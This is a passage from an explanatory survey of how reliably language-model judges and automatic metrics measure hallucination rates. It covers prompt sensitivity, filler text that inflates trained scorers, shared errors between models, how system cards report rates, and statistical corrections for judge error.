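When Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion in GPT-5-mini's prompt, about a third of its labels changed. Rewording a question while keeping the criterion has a much smaller effect. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured it with 250 statements from TruthfulQA. One version of the prompt might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate", with YES or NO as the only possible replies. Each judge received both versions twice, so the researchers could subtract its ordinary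 inconsistency:

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of the same prompt − agreement between the two wordings

| Judge | Same verdict when the prompt is repeated | Same verdict when the prompt is reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
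| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% |

Switching between paired instructions lowered the judges' agreement with their own verdicts by an average of 5.7 percentage points across 24 judges. The drop seems small for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its agreement started lower because it already contradicted itself on 9% of repeats. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

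Rating scales are more sensitive to wording. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording led to a loss of 18.1 points. Grouping the ratings into high and low afterwards reduced the loss to 7.4, so most of the extra instability came from the number of options. Testers who need stable labels therefore have a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions. Using a bigger judge does not reliably fix this, since the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on the factual statements.

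The wording of a judge's prompt can affect its detection of some kinds of error far more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested judges on models' written reasoning, the share of omissions that the judge detected varied by 59 percentage points between prompts, but its detection of hallucinations stayed high under two of those prompts.

A tester can run several wordings of the judge's prompt and report how much the result varies. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this good advice but point out that the tester must repeat the work for every new judge. Varying the wording also can't reveal a mistake the judge makes under every wording.

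The order of the material affects the verdict mainly when a judge compares two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of verdicts from stronger models from MiniMax. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposes running both orders and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Most hallucination metrics avoid the problem because they judge one answer at a time.

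### Repeated runs and new model versions

Setting a judge's temperature to zero often fails to make its replies repeatable, though it should. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on the same pairs of answers. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when servers process many requests together, but did not test this.

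Random changes of this kind largely cancel out over many texts. When ten models were ranked by Gemini's verdicts, the top group was the same in all ten runs, although some adjacent models in the middle swapped places. Rankings based on the verdicts of two versions of Claude Sonnet were less stable, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Verdicts on single factual statements seem steadier. In *JudgeSense*, 14 of the 25 judges gave the same verdict at least 99% of the time when the prompt was repeated. How the prompts are sent also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated all its factual verdicts when the researchers sent each statement directly, but only 91% of them when an agent program sent the statements in batches of fifty and the researchers couldn't control the temperature.

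Ayyagari recommends doing at least five runs and publishing how often the verdicts change. This addresses random variation but not consistent mistakes.

The same model name can also refer to different models over time. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not compare Claude Sonnet across their two set-ups because the agent program's "Sonnet" was a later generation than the one they had called directly. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. Neither paper shows how much an update changes factual verdicts. The effect could be large, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini behaved very differently with the same faithfulness prompt. Testers can guard against this by recording the exact model version and rerunning a fixed set of labelled answers whenever it changes.

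### Filler sentences and other surface features

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) asked whether metrics respond to facts or to surface features of a summary. They compared a prompted GPT-4o-mini with five other metrics: QuestEval, SummaC, MiniCheck, and the trained scorers UniEval and AlignScore.

Researchers trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap with the source. A summary was "easy" if the classifier was right and confident, and "hard" if it was wrong and confident. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. Some of this drop comes from how the groups were defined, because the hard group contains only summaries whose surface features suggest the wrong label. Summaries that annotators had mislabelled would also tend to fall into the hard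 group.

A more direct test compared summaries that contained an error with a version that a person had minimally corrected and several versions that GPT-4 had reworded without being asked to change the facts. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original and the reworded ones about the same. Only GPT-4o-mini did this consistently. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections, while MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when the rewording expressed the same fact with a negation.

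Adding a random sentence from the source to the summary raised most of the other metrics' scores about as much as correcting the error did. If a metric measures the share of supported text, its score should rise slightly when a true sentence is added. But the summary still contains the error, so it is misleading for the score to rise as much as it would after a correction.

The last test looked for text that raises scores without saying anything. Ramprasad and Wallace searched the highest-scoring summaries for typical word pairs and built the fragment "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence that merely asserts that the summary agrees with the document. The results for SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck were striking:

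- Either phrase alone, in place of a summary, scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries.
- Either phrase at the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction.
- These gains were often larger than the difference between summaries by large models and summaries by small ones.

In one example, which the researchers chose for effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the British release of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same sentence with filler added. With a threshold of 0.5, the filler would cause a hallucination to be accepted. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed in this test. This is good evidence that simple filler affects prompt-based scoring less than it affects the trained scorers, although it comes from one judge and one prompt.

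### Length and tone in newer judges

Tests of newer judges mostly have them choose the better of two answers, so the results bear only indirectly on factual verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that stronger judges were less biased towards answers with harmless padding but still not neutral, with bias falling from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

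Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and seven ordinary language models. In the test of tone, both answers were correct but one was clearer. When the clearer answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased overall and hardly ever changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

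This result shows that tone can outweigh clarity. It doesn't show that tone makes judges accept a false statement, and none of the four tones was confident. Instructions also seem to be a weak remedy for bias, since several decision models still favoured an answer attributed to a famous model even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the assistants' names.

Answer length is hard to treat as a pure bias because a longer answer has more room for errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, simple statistics about answer length did about as well as elaborate hallucination detectors. But a longer answer also gives a judge more chances to flag a true claim by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of each other, and an answer counts as a hallucination if any claim is flagged. The judge will then flag 14% of entirely true answers with three claims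 and 64% of those with twenty. Reporting results per claim avoids this effect.

### Metrics that agree on accuracy but not on errors

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia compared five metrics on the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. Two were prompted judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and three were MiniCheck models. The best two, GPT-4-Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had almost the same balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%), but they often flagged different claims. On five of the datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. A researcher who used these flags to study a generator's weaknesses could reach different conclusions depending on the metric.

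Metrics with equal accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. On summaries of media interviews, where all five metrics scored between 68% and 72%, GPT-4-Turbo underestimated one generator's share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. For whole summaries, its largest underestimate was 29.8 points. The two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the rates for the same generators.

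On the RAGTruth datasets, all the metrics flagged more hallucinations than the human labels did. Some of the extra hallucinations may be real, because the original annotators seem to have missed many.

The metrics were also less accurate for some generators than for others. On RAGTruth's recent news, GPT-4-Turbo was off by 7.3 points for small generators but by 0.8 for large ones. When Godbole and Jia compared generators in pairs, GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck 20%. Each mistake was either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that they did show. No metric identified the significantly worse generator as the better one.

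The metrics tended to accept unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source, so a generator that paraphrases well can look less faithful than one that copies.

Godbole and Jia then tried three ways to improve the estimated rates. They labelled claims from one generator, used those claims to adjust the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and measured its average error on the other five generators.

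| RAGTruth dataset | No adjustment | Threshold that best matches the labelled rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | Correction for known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 3.9 points | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Choosing the threshold to match the labelled rate helped every time, while choosing it for accuracy made every estimate worse. A threshold that sorts individual claims well can therefore give a poor estimate of the rate. The correction for known error rates failed on three of the four datasets. It worked especially badly when the labelled claims came from the best generator, because those claims contained too few hallucinations to estimate the error rates well.

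All these figures come from judges built on older models. The disagreement between metrics and the preference for copied wording could be smaller in current models, but high average accuracy alone would not show that either problem has disappeared.

### Very long sources

Some metrics can process only a few hundred words at a time, so they split a long source into chunks and accept a claim if any chunk supports it. This method can fail when a claim combines facts from distant parts of the document. To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens.

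Some claims matched the wording of the whole document better than that of any one chunk. For these claims, splitting the document into chunks changed the verdict from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change stayed below 5%. Splitting therefore penalises generators that combine information from different parts of a long text.

Giving the judge the whole source removes the damage from splitting, and current language models can usually read all of it. But this experiment doesn't show how accurately a prompted judge uses a very long source. Pipelines that retrieve a few short passages for each claim can have the same problem as MiniCheck.

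### Hedges and refusals

A hedge can change which claim the judge checks. If an answer says that the imaginary astronomer Elsa Brandt "is said to have discovered a comet", the judge can check either whether she discovered one or whether people say she did. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research that found that hedging and reporting words disrupt language models' decisions about whether one text follows from another. Hedged answers were also among GPT-5 mini's false alarms on TruthfulQA. An explicit rule at least defines the right verdict, as SimpleQA's does by counting a hedged contradiction as incorrect.

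The verdict on a refusal often depends more on the tester's rule than on the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, SimpleQA puts it in a separate category and FActScore leaves it out. When Kulkarni and colleagues compared generators, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but higher scores from the prompted judge. A separate category for refusals solves most of the problem, because a judge can recognise a refusal without checking any facts.

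### Languages other than English

In *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024) had a multilingual model write biographies in 19 languages. They checked the biographies with word overlap and an entailment model, but not with a prompted judge. Native speakers labelled subsets of the English and Chinese texts. On those subsets, the entailment model detected false sentences reasonably well but had trouble with single facts, and word overlap was ineffective.

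For the other languages, the researchers could only compare automatic scores with each other. They checked each biography against Wikipedia and against the model's other biographies of the same person. The correlation between the two entailment scores was 0.55 in English and 0.56 in Chinese, but only 0.05 in Korean and 0.09 in Finnish. At least one of the scores must be unreliable in Korean and Finnish. The model also produced very little usable text in those languages, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem is due to the metric.

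Prompted judges may do better because language models now handle many languages well. HaluCheck tests them in English and Chinese, but both languages have plenty of training data. A tester working in Finnish or Korean should have native speakers label a sample before trusting a judge's results.

### What the judge has not learned

A closed-book judge that learned a common myth in training may accept the myth and reject the correction. It also has no information about events after its training data ends, so it may reject a correct answer that names a newly elected president.

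A judge model can misgrade an answer even when it can solve the problem itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4 could solve a problem when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answers it had to grade. The paper proposes having the judge solve the problem first, then giving it that solution as a reference when it grades. This helps only if the judge can solve the problem.

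### Shared errors and self-preference

A judge may be too lenient towards a related generator for two reasons. Both models may have learned the same falsehood (shared error), or the judge may favour text in its own style, whether or not it is true (self-preference). A tester can tell these apart by rewriting the generator's claims in another style. If the judge still accepts a false claim, style is probably not the reason.

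Several papers cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence of self-preference. Ayyagari summarises it as finding that judges recognise and prefer their own outputs. But a judge can prefer its own text without misjudging its accuracy, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's hallucination labels were about as accurate for its own output as for another model's. It is therefore unclear how much self-preference distorts hallucination metrics.

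The evidence that models share errors is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were accurate. Using another company's model as the judge should therefore reduce shared errors, but accurate models from different companies still have many in common.

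*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. The models graded texts against written criteria, so some of the "errors" may reflect unwritten habits of the human graders.

Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for correlated votes, by which the same panel is right only 82% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. In the paper's own experiment, majority voting was not a general remedy. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as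 much information as two independent votes.

Agreement between judges can't reveal these errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement usually assume independent errors, and that models which consistently share an error don't contradict each other. The remedy has to come from outside the models, from search results, a reference answer or a person.

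### How far evidence helps

Evidence usually improves a judge's verdicts. In Gharsallah and colleagues' summary of the FELM benchmark, retrieved documents consistently helped judges based on GPT-4, while step-by-step reasoning helped only the stronger model. The judges were still far from reliable. Web search also helped the much newer judges in HaluCheck.

How much evidence helps depends on whether it is right and whether the judge follows it. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles that had been altered to support a false claim. The model should have scored a summary containing that claim above a true summary that the article didn't support, but it scored the true one higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The score gap between supported and unsupported summaries was also smaller when the article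 was false. The judge's memory clearly affected its scores but seldom reversed their order.

GPT-4o relied on its memory much more when the evidence was a short reference answer. Lee and colleagues included a dataset of questions whose answers change over time. When they replaced the right answer with a random one of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%. It fell only from 98.0% to 89.6% when the replacement was a plausible wrong answer. The smaller drop is probably closer to what happens when a fact changes, because a new champion or minister is usually a plausible answer. The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one. Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference.

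GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A judge that follows the reference answer this closely can grade a recent answer correctly even if its own knowledge is out of date, as long as the reference is current. But if the reference is wrong, the judge will reject correct answers and accept those that repeat the mistake.

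## What does a published hallucination rate tell a reader?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report published with the model, states that one version, GPT-5-main, made errors in 9.6% of its factual claims, compared with 12.9% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A judge that could also search the web then checked the responses for major and minor factual errors.

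The chart OpenAI published with these results shows three numbers for each generator. GPT-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and o3 is its predecessor.

| Generator | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
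| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The first column includes minor errors and the second does not, so 4.8% isn't the share of GPT-5-thinking's responses that contain an error. Its responses average about 7.5 claims, so if the errors in 4.5% of claims were spread at random, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one. Most of the errors must therefore be minor or concentrated in a few responses, and the chart doesn't show how often a response is free of errors.

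The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. GPT-5-main's share of incorrect claims is 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but its share of responses with a major error is 44% lower. This difference may be partly because GPT-5-main makes fewer claims per response, about 6.5 compared with 7.8, and so has fewer chances to make a major error.

### What the 75% validation covers

OpenAI checked the judge by having people independently assess claims that the judge had extracted from the responses. The people and the judge agreed on 75% of the claims. People saw only the extracted claims, so the check didn't test whether the judge had missed any false statements, which would also be left out of the hallucination rate.

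The 75% agreement is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report alongside it how many claims the judge and the people each marked as wrong. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the judge flagged about 10% of claims. If people had also flagged 10%, but at random, the two would have agreed on 82% of claims (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90). The reported agreement is lower than that, so the validation sample probably contained more errors or more disputed claims than ordinary traffic. If so, the 75% doesn't show how often the judge is right in normal use.

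OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible because GPT-4 was also right in most of its disagreements with crowd workers in the 2023 test of long answers. But OpenAI reviewed only the disagreements and doesn't say how often the judge was right. The validation gives some reason to trust the judge's verdicts, but not enough information to correct the published rates.

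### A separate pipeline for public prompts

For a second set of results, OpenAI used prompts from LongFact and FActScore and a different judge. One instance of o3 listed all the factual claims in a response that were relevant to the prompt. Another instance received the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and response. It checked each claim with a browsing tool and marked it true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with and without web access.

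The 75% agreement figure is for the judge used on ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI reports no such figure for this pipeline. In its description of the pipeline, OpenAI also doesn't specify how it counts "unsure" verdicts. For obscure subjects, whether these verdicts count as errors could change the rate considerably.

The choice of judge probably didn't cause GPT-5-thinking's lead. o3 judged its own responses as well as GPT-5-thinking's, so any errors it made when answering and then missed when judging would have made o3 look better. Web access should also have exposed some of these errors.

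### Later system cards

The main hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses de-identified conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measures how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

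This is a sensible way to check whether a new model avoids known mistakes. It doesn't estimate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out, and it misses errors that users didn't notice. The selection can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models are equally accurate but tend to get different questions wrong. A test built from conversations in which users caught the older model's errors will contain more of the questions that model tends to get wrong, so the newer model will score better even though it is no more accurate overall. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models produced the flagged responses, so the size of this effect is unknown.

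OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same test and warns more clearly that the error rates should be much higher than in production. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. Neither card's section on these tests names the judge or reports a comparison with human labels, so both give less information about the judging than the GPT-5 card did.

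The GPT-5.6 card also describes a pre-release test in which OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response, and used a judge to look for problems such as fabricated facts. OpenAI did not treat the increases it found as particularly high-risk, partly because fabricated facts were very rare and partly because the judge for them was known to have lower precision.

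Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, tests the model without web search on the public questions from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Anthropic reports the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and a net score, which is the share correct minus the share incorrect. Mythos 5.1's net score was 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference was within the error bars. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

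In the same card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 does better than earlier models on "input hallucination", or misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages. This is close to faithfulness, while the AA-Omniscience questions test factual correctness. Whether Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than Mythos 5 therefore depends on the kind of hallucination.

### A share of what?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the benchmark's original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The prompt tells the generator to answer only if it is confident. A judge then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, for example, the reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and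 a are the numbers of answers in the four categories, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often the generator gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is quite different from how often it gives a wrong answer across all questions.

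For very knowledgeable models, the hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions answered incorrectly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so the model answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that 12% is divided by the 21% of questions it didn't get right. A model that got 40% right and 24% wrong would have a lower hallucination rate, 40%, despite giving twice as many wrong answers.

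A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy and net score but 15th for hallucination rate.

A user who has already received an answer needs a third number, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. In the original results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26% and 16%. If we ignore partially correct answers, GPT-5 was wrong in about 56% of the answers it gave and Haiku in about 58%. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it declined to answer more often, which is valuable, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

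Published rates for GPT-5's reasoning version range from 4.5% to 81%. The 4.5%, from the GPT-5 card, is the share of claims that contained an error in ordinary conversations with web access. The same card reports 40% on SimpleQA without web access. The 81% comes from more specialised questions and excludes those the model answered correctly. These figures don't contradict each other, but a headline that gives one without its denominator could make GPT-5 look very reliable or very unreliable.

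The net score avoids some of these problems because it counts every question. But a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. Jackson and colleagues note that this is unlikely in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The original judge was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it matched manual grading better than three other models, including GPT-5. They don't give the level of agreement in their account of the grading. They also found that scores hardly changed over ten repeated runs, but the same mistakes could have recurred in each run.

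The table compares what the developers and Artificial Analysis disclose in the sections that describe these tests.

| Test | Outputs | What the rate counts | Judge | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ChatGPT prompts | Representative conversations | Claims with any error, or responses with a major error | Unnamed model with web access | 75% agreement on extracted claims |
| GPT-5, public prompts | Long factual answers | Claims with an error | o3 with web access | None reported |
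| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Conversations flagged by users | Responses with any error, or with the flagged error | Not named | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Public AA-Omniscience questions | Correct, incorrect and declined answers | Not named | None reported |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | 6,000 specialised questions | Wrong answers among those not fully correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Best match of four models, no figure given |

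### The same answers with different judges

The choice of judge can greatly change the rate, even when the outputs and the denominator stay the same. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, 300 from each generator. The rates below, calculated from their published error counts, show how much the rate depends on the judge.

| Who or what labelled the answers | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
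|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 57.3% | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, factual-correctness prompt | 34.7% | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual-correctness prompt | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

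Mistral's hallucination rate, measured here as the share of its answers flagged, ranges from 12.7% to 99.0% depending on the judge and the prompt. The annotator flagged 51.0%.

A biased judge may be unreliable even for comparing generators, because its bias can affect some more than others. In the table, the annotator found a gap of 13 percentage points between Gemma and Mistral, while GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt found a gap of 32. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 37% of Gemma's correct answers and 80% of Mistral's. Mistral's answers are longer, so they probably contain more true additions, which GPT-5-mini penalises under this prompt. With the factual-correctness prompt, the gap shrinks to 19 points.

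Using Llama-3-8B to detect hallucinations completely reverses the ranking of the generators. Llama-3-8B missed so many of Mistral's hallucinations that Mistral, which made the most errors, appears to have made the fewest.

A hallucination rate can be nearly right because wrong labels cancel out, as with FActScore's averages. Claude Opus 4.7 put Mistral's rate at 52.3%, very close to the annotator's figure, although it wrongly flagged 24 answers and missed 20 hallucinations. With a different mix of correct and incorrect answers, the rate could have been much further off.

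### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can undo their effect on the rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. The judge's flags come from two groups, the hallucinations it catches and the correct answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

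Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness prompt caught 136 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 0.889, and passed 107 of the 147 correct answers, a specificity of 0.728. Suppose it makes errors at the same rates when judging 1,000 answers from a much better generator, and only 50 of these answers (5%) contain a hallucination.

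| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 259 | 303 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 691 | 697 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 30%, six times the true rate, and only about one flag in seven is right. Applying the formula to the observed rate recovers the true one:

(0.303 + 0.728 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.728 − 1) ≈ 0.05

With this judge, even a generator that never made an error would appear to hallucinate in 27% of its answers. Progress would also be hard to see, because reducing the true rate from 10% to 5% would lower the observed rate only from 33% to 30%.

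False alarms may also be why OpenAI treated its fabricated-facts results with caution. If 20 in 100,000 responses contain a fabricated fact and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones. A judge can therefore be very accurate on a balanced benchmark and still be nearly useless for measuring errors this rare.

By the same formula, if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two generators, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The comparison then ranks the generators correctly but understates the difference. For illustration, if OpenAI's judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for individual claims, the true error rates would be about 6.1% for GPT-5-main and 10.5% for GPT-4o, an improvement of 42% rather than the reported 26%. But if the judge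 wrongly flagged true claims three or four percentage points more often for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-main, that could produce the whole reported gap. Readers can't tell whether this happened because OpenAI doesn't publish the judge's error rates separately for each generator.

### Why error rates may not carry over

On the data from Valjakka and colleagues, measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them to correct every later rate can make a good estimate much worse.

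GPT-5.4's specificity with the factual-correctness prompt was 0.728 on Mistral's answers, but 0.880 on Llama's and 0.914 on Gemma's. For Gemma, its uncorrected rate was 37.7%, almost exactly the annotator's 38.0%. Correcting it with the error rates measured on Mistral gives

(0.377 + 0.728 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.728 − 1) ≈ 0.17

or less than half the annotator's figure. The same thing happens in the other direction. Correcting Mistral's 58.7% with the error rates from Gemma gives about 65%, even further from the annotator's 51.0%.

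Differences in length are one likely reason. The judge's sensitivity can also change, because a stronger generator may make subtler mistakes, which the judge may miss even if it easily spots a weaker model's. The subject, language and type of question also matter. These differences help explain why the correction failed on three of the four RAGTruth datasets when Godbole and Jia applied error rates from one generator to five others. The 5% example above is therefore only arithmetic, not a forecast of how GPT-5.4 would judge a better model's answers.

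If the corrected rate is negative, either the specificity is wrong for the answers being judged or the sample is too small. For example, an observed rate of 20% and an assumed specificity of 0.728 would give a corrected rate of about −12%. The correction also becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the judge then flags correct answers about as often as hallucinations. When GPT-5.4 judged Mistral's answers with the faithfulness prompt, the sum was so close to 1 that the formula's divisor was 0.02. A change of one percentage point in the observed rate would therefore change the corrected rate by 49 points.

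### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A confidence interval for a hallucination rate often accounts only for chance variation in which answers were sampled. In the example with 1,000 answers, the observed rate would be 30.3%, with a 95% interval from 27.5% to 33.1%. That interval is narrow but far from the true rate of 5%. The significance tests in the GPT-5.6 card have a similar limit, because they compare the numbers of flags as if every flag were correct.

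An honest interval for the corrected rate must also include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human labels. A standard approximation for the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + r² × T(1 − T)/m₁] / (S + T − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers and r is the corrected rate. S is the specificity, measured on m₀ correct answers, and T is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ answers with hallucinations.

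With the 147 correct and 153 hallucinated Mistral answers, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the corrected 5% runs from 0 to about 17%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so judging a million more answers would shrink the margin only from 12 points to 11.

To narrow the margin to 2 points, the tester would need human labels for about 4,500 correct answers. Without the judge, people could get about the same margin by labelling a random 460 answers from the new generator. When hallucinations are rare and the judge raises many false alarms, estimating the rate with the judge can take more human work than estimating it without one.

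### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

A better plan is to take the human labels from the same answers that the judge is rating. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large collection of answers, and people label a random sample of them. The tester then uses the sample to measure how far the judge's rate is off and adjusts the overall rate by that amount:

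estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 12.5% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 500 of them and find hallucinations in 65 (13.0%). The judge flags 70 of the same 500 (14.0%), including 58 of the 65 hallucinations. The judge's rate is one percentage point too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 12.5 − 1.0 = 11.5%.

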